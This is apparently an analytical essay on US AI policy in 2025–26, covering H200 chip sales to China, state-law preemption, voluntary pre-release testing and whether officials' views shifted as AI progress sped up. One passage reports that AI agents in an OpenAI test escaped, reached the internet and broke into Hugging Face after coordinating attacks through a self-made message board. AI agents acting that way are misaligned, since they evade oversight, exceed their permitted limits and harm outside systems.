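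Sacks feared that proposals to limit data centres were part of a "fit of pessimism" that could cost America the race, according to Bove's (2026) report from the World Economic Forum in Davos, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. But calls for limits came from both parties, including from Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida.

### Selling chips to China

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower version of its H200, to comply with the limits on those sales. The administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In return, the government was to receive 15% of the revenue. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Xi Jinping then said he was not interested in buying the chips. By September,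 Beijing had told its technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 itself to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the government. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire wrote that the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American chip then available in China. He also thought it better than anything Huawei planned to make for at least two years. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering H200 licences case by case.

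Few chips shipped at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July 2026 he told Congress there had been only "minimal exports", AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

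By then the main obstacle to H200 sales to China was Beijing. James (2026) reported in August that China had let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 of the chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

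The White House defended the sales as a way to win the market-share race. Krishnan told Axios that they took revenue from Huawei and so slowed its technical progress, and Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. In December 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had the most to gain from the sales, warned Congress not to repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). These arguments, like the rest of the case for a market-share race, depend on some lock-in.

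A chip sale to China that looks harmless in a market-share race can look terrible in a threshold race. Epoch AI's figures suggest that of every 100 units of the world's AI computing power, 72 are in the United States and 10 are in China, which leaves 18 elsewhere. If American companies designed all the chips outside China and half of those inside it, American chips supply 95% of the total. Selling China another 10 units would raise that share to 105 out of 110, or 95.5%, but it would also double China's computing power and cut America's advantage from about seven to one to less than four to one.

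In a threshold race this is a large loss. If each doubling of the advantage is worth the same number of months, halving it cuts America's lead by about a third, or one to three months on the 2026 estimates. By the same method, the safety rules whose cost Alexander estimated would cut the lead by between one and two and a half days. An official who opposed those rules because "every month counts" could not consistently favour chip sales on this scale.

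The sale also does little in the market-share race. Sacks had said that America would have won if its technology made up 80% of global compute. On these figures, the American share would be about 90% even if every chip in China were Chinese. The case for selling therefore has to rest on the future risk that Huawei grows in a protected home market and then undercuts American suppliers abroad, as it did in telecoms.

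Events in 2026 count against that argument. Washington allowed the sales, and Beijing protected Huawei's market anyway by limiting how many H200s could enter. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another of the Council's experts, had written that China "buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow". Sales are unlikely to lock in a customer that plans to replace its supplier. If Beijing admits only the chips Huawei cannot replace, American sales add to China's computing power but take very little revenue from Huawei.

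Beijing's limits also kept the damage small. McGuire had feared that Nvidia might sell China three million H200s in a year, which would have at least tripled the computing power China could add at home in that time. Nvidia sold far fewer.

At the Axios event where Krishnan defended the sales, Amodei argued that they were self-defeating even in a contest for market share, because they could help improve Chinese models. His objection did not depend on a threshold. A sale that wins a customer for Nvidia can lose one for an American model developer. McGuire added that, with enough chips, Chinese companies could build data centres around the world and compete with American cloud services. By Krishnan's proposed measure, which counts tokens, a chip sold to a Chinese developer is a loss if it helps that developer take a customer from OpenAI.

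Michael Horowitz, who had compared the AI contest to a marathon, also opposed the H200 decision. He warned that military competition "could peak sooner". Many American commanders believed that Xi wanted to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. Someone can therefore think AI is a slow, ordinary technology and still not want to sell advanced chips to a possible enemy.

The government's cut of the revenue does not fit any of the three views. A seller who hands over 15% must raise its price by about 18% to keep the same income, and one who hands over 25% must raise it by a third, which is a handicap in a race for customers. Axios pointed out that the cut also took cash that American companies could have used to build faster. In a threshold race, the price would hardly matter, because the problem would be that China had the chips.

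The cut makes more sense as a way to raise money, and the sales as part of a trade truce. Trump relaxed the rules after he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025. In November 2026 he suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, ABC News, 2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. So part of the chip policy may have had little to do with how fast AI was improving.

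According to the same report, the administration tightened the rules that month. Data centres in other countries now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

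The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The statement commits America to the "global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from threatening its security. It combines a market-share aim with the older aim of denying chips to a rival. These aims are compatible when officials can easily tell customers from rivals, but they conflict in a country such as Malaysia, which is both a market for American chips and a possible route to China. The title uses "super intelligence" as a new label for AI, not as a forecast. Trump had said at the December signing that he always thought AI should be called "Supreme Intelligence".

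Some in Trump's party had a different race in mind. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said on 3 December that there would be a winner in the race "to control machine intelligence" and that the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Scott is right, Krishnan's metric measures the wrong thing, and the H200 decision was a mistake from the start.

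### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". That comparison suggests a threshold race, since Alexander used nuclear weapons as his example of something a country either has or lacks. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, reported that officials also likened the mission to the Apollo programme.

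The programme itself is much less like a race. Trump told the Department of Energy to build a computing platform from its laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud services and the government's scientific data. Researchers will use it to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one.

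A better fusion reactor would be worth nearly as much to America if China built one a month later. As an attempt to get more inventions out of a general-purpose technology, the mission makes sense even if AI is an ordinary technology that is progressing slowly.

The funding does not match the wartime language either. Trump's order had no defined budget, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, and much of the work was "subject to available appropriations", so it depended on money from Congress. Five private companies were meanwhile spending more than $400 billion a year, so to the extent that the country was mobilising for AI, companies were doing most of it.

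Trump's precautions also suggest that he did not expect the platform to produce anything like a bomb. He asked for cybersecurity, vetting of outside partners and protection of classified data, but not for tests of whether the new models could help a user make a weapon, even though the work would cover nuclear energy and biotechnology. An official who took the Manhattan Project comparison literally would have wanted those tests.

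### State laws

The administration failed to get preemption of state AI laws into a defence bill that Congress had to pass, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Trump signed an executive order instead on 11 December 2025. "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation," he declared, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025). The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state laws and the commerce secretary 90 days to identify state laws that conflicted with the new policy, according to TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress.

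At the signing, Sacks argued for consistency. He said state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had passed more than 100 of them, and that "50 states running in 50 different directions" made no sense. He promised not to oppose laws protecting children. His argument works at any speed of progress, because conflicting rules are always a nuisance for companies. But it supports having one set of rules, which could be strict.

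Trump wanted companies to go to a single source for approval, and he added, "You could have disapproval too, but it's got to be one source." Six months later Sacks was campaigning against a similar arrangement, which he called an FDA for AI. Trump may have been thinking mostly of construction permits, since the state bills on frontier models mostly required publication, not approval.

Sacks also overstated the problem. According to Bove, he worried at Davos in January 2026 that America could lose the race if the states had "1,200 different AI laws". The states would have that many only if they passed roughly every bill he had counted in December.

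The other argument at the signing was that America had to win. "There's only going to be one winner here," Trump said, and he later predicted that only one country would "really" benefit. Bessent called the contest "pass/fail versus China" and said there was no use in having Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, if Chinese AI could get around it. Both men were describing a fast-moving and decisive technology. An AI that can get around a missile shield is dangerous enough that the government should want to know what the most capable American models can do.

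Four months earlier, Sacks had welcomed the fact that no company was winning outright. He and Trump could both be right, because five American companies could together beat China without any of them beating the others. Chinese models had been catching up too, though, and a shortage of chips was the thing most likely to stop them, but Trump had agreed to sell China H200 chips three days before the signing.

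Gary Marcus's prediction that nobody will win the race fits the narrow gap between American and Chinese models better than Trump's prediction does. It fits chips less well, because America still has a long lead there.

Trump also said several times that America was leading China "by a lot". If it was, the argument from a thin lead fails, and America could accept the few days' delay that safety rules would cause. A comfortable lead would also make selling H200s less reckless. But in the same answer, Trump said failing to act against state laws would be the greatest gift China had ever received. A country that is far ahead doesn't lose the race because some of its companies must publish safety plans or Colorado has a law on discrimination.

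A reporter asked Trump whether he worried more about losing the race or about AI's threat to humanity, and he answered, "Both." Unlike Sacks in August, he did not claim that the danger was remote. Someone who worries about both has a reason to replace the state laws with a federal safety rule, or at least to leave them in place until one exists. But in his order, Trump told officials to begin challenging state laws before Congress had passed any national standard.

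The table matches each policy with the view of AI that makes best sense of it, and with what officials said.

| Policy | View of AI it needs | Official statement that fits | Official statement that conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster data-centre permits | Any of the three | Sacks: "let them cook" | None |
| Counting on a build-out of $700 billion a year | Fast growth in use or capability | Trump: AI could be 50% or 60% of the economy | Sacks: models need heavy prompting and checking |
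| Selling H20s and H200s to China | Slow, with lock-in | Krishnan: "The metric is market share" | Bessent: "pass/fail versus China" |
| Taking 15% or 25% of the revenue | None of the three; it raises money | Trump called the 25% a tariff | Krishnan: "The metric is market share" |
| Banning the best chips and limiting remote access | Fast and decisive, or a military contest | Bessent: Chinese AI could get around Golden Dome | Sacks: better for Chinese AI to run on American chips |
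| Genesis Mission | Slow and ordinary is enough | Trump: AI can speed up scientific discovery | Trump: as urgent as the Manhattan Project |
| One national standard in place of state laws | Any of the three | Sacks: states are running in 50 directions | None |
| Challenging state laws before a standard exists | Fast and decisive, with delay worse than the danger | Trump: "only going to be one winner" | Trump: America is leading "by a lot" |

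## Whether the argument changed when AI progress sped up in 2026

The policies of 2025 are only a rough guide to what officials believed, because people can support a policy for several reasons at once. How people respond when the evidence changes is more revealing. The evidence about AI progress changed a great deal in 2026, so it is possible to test whether anyone's opposition to safety rules had depended on progress being slow.

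### How the test works

Someone who opposed safety rules because progress was slow should have opposed them less once it sped up. In the earlier illustration, where g is the pace of progress, a rule sets America back by 5g in the race and prevents harm worth 4g². The two are equal when g is 1.25, and above that the rule does more good than harm. If g was 1 until October 2025, METR's November estimate puts it at about 2, and even the low end of METR's range is 1.3. An official who accepted these made-up numbers and rejected the rule in 2025 should have wanted it by the end of 2026.

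Still, someone could reasonably have kept the same opinion. A person who thinks the rule prevents harm worth only g² should keep rejecting it until g reaches 5. Others may have opposed rules for reasons unrelated to pace, such as distrust of regulators. Sacks had denied only that a rapid take-off was under way. A new model with alarming abilities is evidence that gains have not shrunk, but he never said they had, so most of what happened before November did not contradict him.

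The proposals also became stricter. The state bills of 2025 would mostly have made developers publish safety plans. By the summer of 2026, policymakers in Washington were arguing about whether the government should be able to block the release of an AI model. Someone could become more worried about AI and still not want the government to have that power.

Another invented example shows how much this weakens the test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an official's opposition to a set of rules depended on slow progress. If it did, the official has a 30% chance of still opposing the same rules after a year of fast progress. If it did not, the chance is 90%. Continued opposition then lowers the probability that slow progress was the reason from 50% to 25%. But if the rules have become so strict that the 30% chance rises to 70%, continued opposition lowers that probability only to 44%.

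### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software very quickly, and kept it from the public because of safety concerns. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by May, and the White House was preparing to vet new models before they went on sale. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it. The Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models.

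This was a large change for an administration that had revoked Biden's testing order on its first day. Three weeks later, Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The White House was also preparing guidance to help agencies use Anthropic's models, two months after the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event. According to Newsday, he told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he would not do anything to "get in the way of that lead". The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Politico's sources, reported that the delay came after Sacks took the industry's concerns to the president. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science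 and Technology.

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June without a ceremony. He told officials to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

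The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* found that both versions were voluntary and ruled out licensing, although The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the draft's testing mandatory, and some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". So the cancelled signing shortened the period of government access, but the draft had no approval system to remove.

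The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Trump also gave the kind of reason that the test looks for, in effect that better models called for more oversight. He wrote that advanced AI capabilities brought "new national security considerations", and the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), explained that these considerations emerge as capabilities increase.

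The change of mind was narrow, however. The order covers models based only on their ability to hack, so it would not cover one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

Thirty days is also long compared with the delay from the leading safety bills, which Scott Alexander estimated would have set America back in the race by less than a week. Six months before signing the order, Trump had told officials to challenge state AI laws, arguing that delay would help China, yet the order invited companies to give the government a month for tests. He could reply that the scheme is voluntary and that companies can prepare their launches during the tests, but he evidently thought some risks justified a delay.

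### Models held back

Later in June the White House went further and asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages. A similar directive had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Mythos returned on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress".

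Officials had promised not to create a licensing system, but companies were now waiting for permission. Sacks objected that Trump had declared a race a year earlier and had rightly said the way to win was to be "pro-innovation". He wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers explained how the incident had started at a conference in August, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. AI agents struggling with security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partly working attacks and handed out jobs.

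In August 2025 Sacks claimed that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives and needed heavy prompting and checking. Strictly speaking, the claim about objectives may have survived this episode, since people had given the agents their tasks. The claim about prompting and checking did not, because the agents organised themselves without being prompted to and nobody checked their work in time to stop the break-in.

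On 4 August the White House settled the voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, but did not publish it. Nolan's sources said it appeared to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones. That is understandable, since Washington cannot make Moonshot hand anything over, but it means the closest rivals to American models face no review, as Sacks had warned.

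Under one reported term of the framework, a developer's own staff would have limited access to a model while the government reviews it. This matters more if AI is speeding up AI research, because a company that uses its best model to build the next one would lose research time as well as sales. A take-off would depend on this use of AI, so the rule might be one of the few in America that could slow one down, though for a month at most.

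### Kimi K3 and Sacks's changing evidence

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, was the first Chinese model to top the front-end coding ranking. It also placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text models, at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks called this "concerning", Axios reported. He said he wanted to address risks "in a targeted way", without the controls he attributed to hysteria and to companies seeking rules that would protect them from competitors.

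Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed the power to block releases that Amodei favoured, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Kimi K3 was a reasonable thing for Sacks to raise in reply, since customers may buy from China while American companies wait for approval. But he had drawn much the same conclusion from very different evidence:

| Date | What Sacks pointed to | What he concluded |
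|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 was close behind OpenAI's o1 | Trump was right to revoke Biden's order |
| August 2025 | American companies kept overtaking one another | The "doomers" were wrong, and competition helps America win |
| January 2026 | Calls to limit data centres, and a possible 1,200 state laws | Pessimism could cost America the race |
| June 2026 | A lead of only six to nine months | An FDA for AI could hand the race to China |
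| July 2026 | A Chinese model at or near the frontier | Data-centre bans and approval before release are how America loses |
| September 2026 | American AI companies asking for a slowdown | They can slow themselves down, with no approval process |

Only the August 2025 post contains no argument about safety rules. In the others, Sacks gave the same advice even as the size of the lead varied and the threat came from Beijing, state legislatures or Anthropic. The January 2026 warning, which Bove reported from Davos, is a useful baseline because it came three months before Mythos. In June Sacks repeated it while conceding that Mythos was at the level of a cyber weapon.

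Sacks's position shifted a little. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he praised the June order because it "expressly forbids" new licensing. He had celebrated the end of Biden's much smaller testing scheme, though that one was compulsory, so praising a government testing scheme was new for him.

Sacks also told Fox Business in June that there was "very little evidence" of imminent catastrophe, then said that he was open to evidence and that the government should act if there was a real problem. The article quotes no example of the evidence he would accept. The Hugging Face break-in came a month later, and in September he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). One break-in is not a catastrophe, so he was entitled to say that. But if he had said in June what would change his mind, everyone could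 now check whether it had happened.

His response to Kimi K3 is also hard to reconcile with another argument he made that month. On *All-In* he defended American developers who build on Chinese open-weight models, such as the start-ups Cursor and Thinking Machines. He said that calling such models tainted by intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He reasoned that a model is no longer Chinese once Americans run and modify it on their own computers (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

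That view is sensible if the race is measured in compute, but it is a way of losing if the race is measured in tokens, as Sriram Krishnan measures it. Sacks treated Kimi K3 as a threat when he argued against regulation and as a free ingredient when he argued against Anthropic. It can be both, but someone who considers it a free ingredient has less reason to be alarmed by the threat.

### The September argument

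By September the heads of the leading American companies, including Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis (co-founder of Google DeepMind), had called for slower development, according to Pantazi (2026) in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*. Altman had changed his position the most, having told the Senate in May 2025 that approval before release would be "disastrous".

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports that Sacks had already mocked Amodei's proposals in August as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Yet he answered the call for a slowdown by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead with one. He wrote that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He rejected their requests to Washington for antitrust relief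 and an approval process. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, summarises his view that product liability and the market already discipline AI companies.

Sacks's advice doesn't fit well with what he had said in June and July. If every month counts in the race with China, a month that OpenAI and Anthropic give up voluntarily does as much damage as one they lose to a regulator. He may have been calling their bluff, or he may have expected other American companies to carry on without them. Taken at face value, though, his advice suggests that he minded government control more than delay.

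It also ignores a difficulty that the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby raised in July on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. The heads of the companies might all like to spend more on safety, but none can do so unless the others do too. His guest, Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, saw a problem with solving this by regulation. A regulator that held every company in place would keep the leader in first place, which could be worth $250 billion more in market value than second. Both points help explain why the companies wanted the government involved, and why Sacks suspected them of wanting protection.

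Even when Sacks no longer needed to argue that progress was slow, he preferred product liability, a remedy that depends on slow progress more than he acknowledged. Under product liability, a company pays damages after it has hurt someone. This works reasonably well when accidents are small and companies have time to learn from them, but badly when a disaster is too big for the company to pay for or a new danger arrives before the courts have dealt with the last one.

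In response, Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and repeated his slogan that whoever wins AI wins (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He called the fear of AI a hoax, as he had climate change and his impeachments. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, and said that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. Sacks and his *All-In* co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI.

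The previous December, Trump had told a reporter that he worried about both losing the race and AI's threat to humanity. Mythos, the suspension of two Anthropic models and the Hugging Face break-in all came between that answer and his use of the word "hoax". These events strengthened the evidence of danger, so his concern should have grown if he was judging the danger by the evidence, but he expressed less of it.

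He rejected guardrails, but his actions were less dismissive. In the same post, he boasted that his administration had stopped "AI 'people'" from doing bad things and had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

On 19 September Trump promised an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, and said that the government would not "hinder or stifle" AI but would use existing laws against bad behaviour. That day he again dismissed the idea that AI might become a superintelligence that threatened humanity, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Ten days later he signed an order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. In it he told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

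In early October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it, with Vance and Bessent as members. Choosing the head of the intelligence agencies fits the June order, in which he treated AI mainly as a security problem.

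Xi Jinping was due at the White House in late September to discuss AI, with the heads of American companies present. An agreement with Xi would be the obvious solution for someone who objects to safety rules because China would not follow them. Neither government sounded eager. Trump wanted no slowdown, and on 14 September a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry criticised the calls for one as "fear-mongering". Still, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, argued that month that AI threatened Communist Party rule and needed more control, according to *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026).

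METR's November report on Anthropic bore most directly on Sacks's 2025 argument. Sacks had questioned METR's independence two months earlier, and his concern had some basis, given how much evidence Anthropic had removed from the report. But METR's findings were also the best available to outsiders, and someone who had already rejected METR as a source would learn little from them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that by 3 December Amodei had published a second essay on slowing frontier AI development, which proposed legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken alone. Those steps are a small trial of Sacks's suggestion that companies restrain themselves.

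### Four explanations

Schneider made the best-known argument that officials sincerely changed their minds. He said that before Mythos the Trump administration "didn't believe" that AI was deeply strange and would disrupt society. Officials saw it as a normal technology that was exciting and good for growth, and Republicans oppose regulation. Mallaby thought that as late as March officials would have laughed at the suggestion that they would soon hold back an American model for safety reasons.

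Schneider was talking informally and did not cite any official. His account is also too simple, because the action plan of July 2025 already included tests of frontier models for national security risks, and Trump's answer to the reporter came four months before Mythos. But it fits the timing of the change and the reason the White House gave for it in June. If he is right, the critics have a stronger case against the officials of 2025, who thought AI was a normal technology while telling the country that losing the race was unthinkable.

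The small budget for testing AI is the best evidence against a thorough change of mind in the administration. Mallaby said that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had an annual budget of $10 million and had gone through two leaders in three months. Its British counterpart has about $50 million, according to Schneider. An administration that had come to see frontier models as weapons could have found more money, although the National Security Agency is doing some of the testing and its budget is secret. If officials also tested for biological weapons and loss of control, it would be easier to believe that they had reconsidered AI in general and not just hacking.

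Another possibility is that hardly anyone changed their mind and different members of the coalition won at different times. Officials inside the White House fought for weeks before the June order. Some wanted an FDA for AI, while Sacks went to the president to argue against even the voluntary draft. The policy then moved back and forth, with a cancelled signing, a signed order, two suspended models, and a presidential declaration that it was all a hoax. This looks more like a struggle than a steady revision of beliefs.

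The coalition explanation works well for Sacks, who hardly moved, but less well for Trump, who took several positions himself. One could test it on others by comparing what the same person said before and after Mythos. Lutnick and Bessent would be good subjects because both dealt with AI policy throughout. Sriram Krishnan would be the best. He said in 2025 that GPT-5 had "effectively proven wrong" the notion of imminent AGI, so his current view of AGI would show whether that claim was ever a reason for his policy or only convenient to say.

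A third explanation is that people like Sacks have always believed in light regulation and use whatever evidence is at hand to support it. Axios described his advice after Kimi K3 as the same prescription he had championed for years. His allies' views also predate the slowdown argument. In his 2023 manifesto, which Hyams quotes, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called this "a form of murder". That argument becomes stronger if AI improves quickly. Silicon Valley was using China as an argument against regulation by 2018, according to "When the Chips are Down" by Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors.

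Many people firmly and honestly believe that regulation usually does more harm than good, and they may be right. But someone who opposes AI rules for that reason should not cite slow progress instead, because listeners will assume that fast progress would change the conclusion. This explanation can be tested by asking people in advance what would make them accept a compulsory rule. If they can name something and then accept the rule when it happens, their belief is less fixed than it looks. If they can't, their opposition never depended much on the pace of progress.

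Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, prefers the fourth explanation, financial interest. He calls the race argument a "self-serving con" and points out that the loudest advocates of speed have direct financial ties to AI's growth, and that the administration warning about China is also selling it Nvidia chips. Hyams isn't neutral either, since he sits on the board of a political fundraising group that campaigns for AI guardrails.

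Schneider similarly imagined officials reasoning that they had money from Andreessen's firm, that Andreessen was advising them, and that if he said AI was fine, it was fine. In that case, financial interest would have caused their disbelief, but their later change of mind could still be honest.

Sacks's positions suit an investor in start-ups. In his August 2025 post, as quoted by Axios, he called the lack of a single dominant model "great news for the startup ecosystem". Start-ups also gain from free Chinese models and would struggle with approval rules that only large companies can afford. But Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation, and Altman's company stood to lose a great deal from the slowdown he requested. Sacks thinks such companies want rules that keep out competitors. Each side can explain the other's opinions by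 money, so we can learn very little from the mere fact that someone has a financial interest.

Electoral interest does not explain Trump's position either, since he took the less popular side seven weeks before the midterm elections. In the week that he called AI's dangers a hoax, polls found that 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, and that 61% of likely voters opposed building AI data centres. Basu suggests a more personal motive, that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own and calls for safety as an attempt to take it from him.

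The best evidence on whether money influences recommendations for light regulation would come from a case in which light regulation hurt the investor recommending it. Chip sales and open-weight models do not qualify, because the looser policy was also more profitable for many of Sacks's allies. A proposal to let American companies copy one another's models as freely as Sacks wants them to copy Moonshot's would be a better test.
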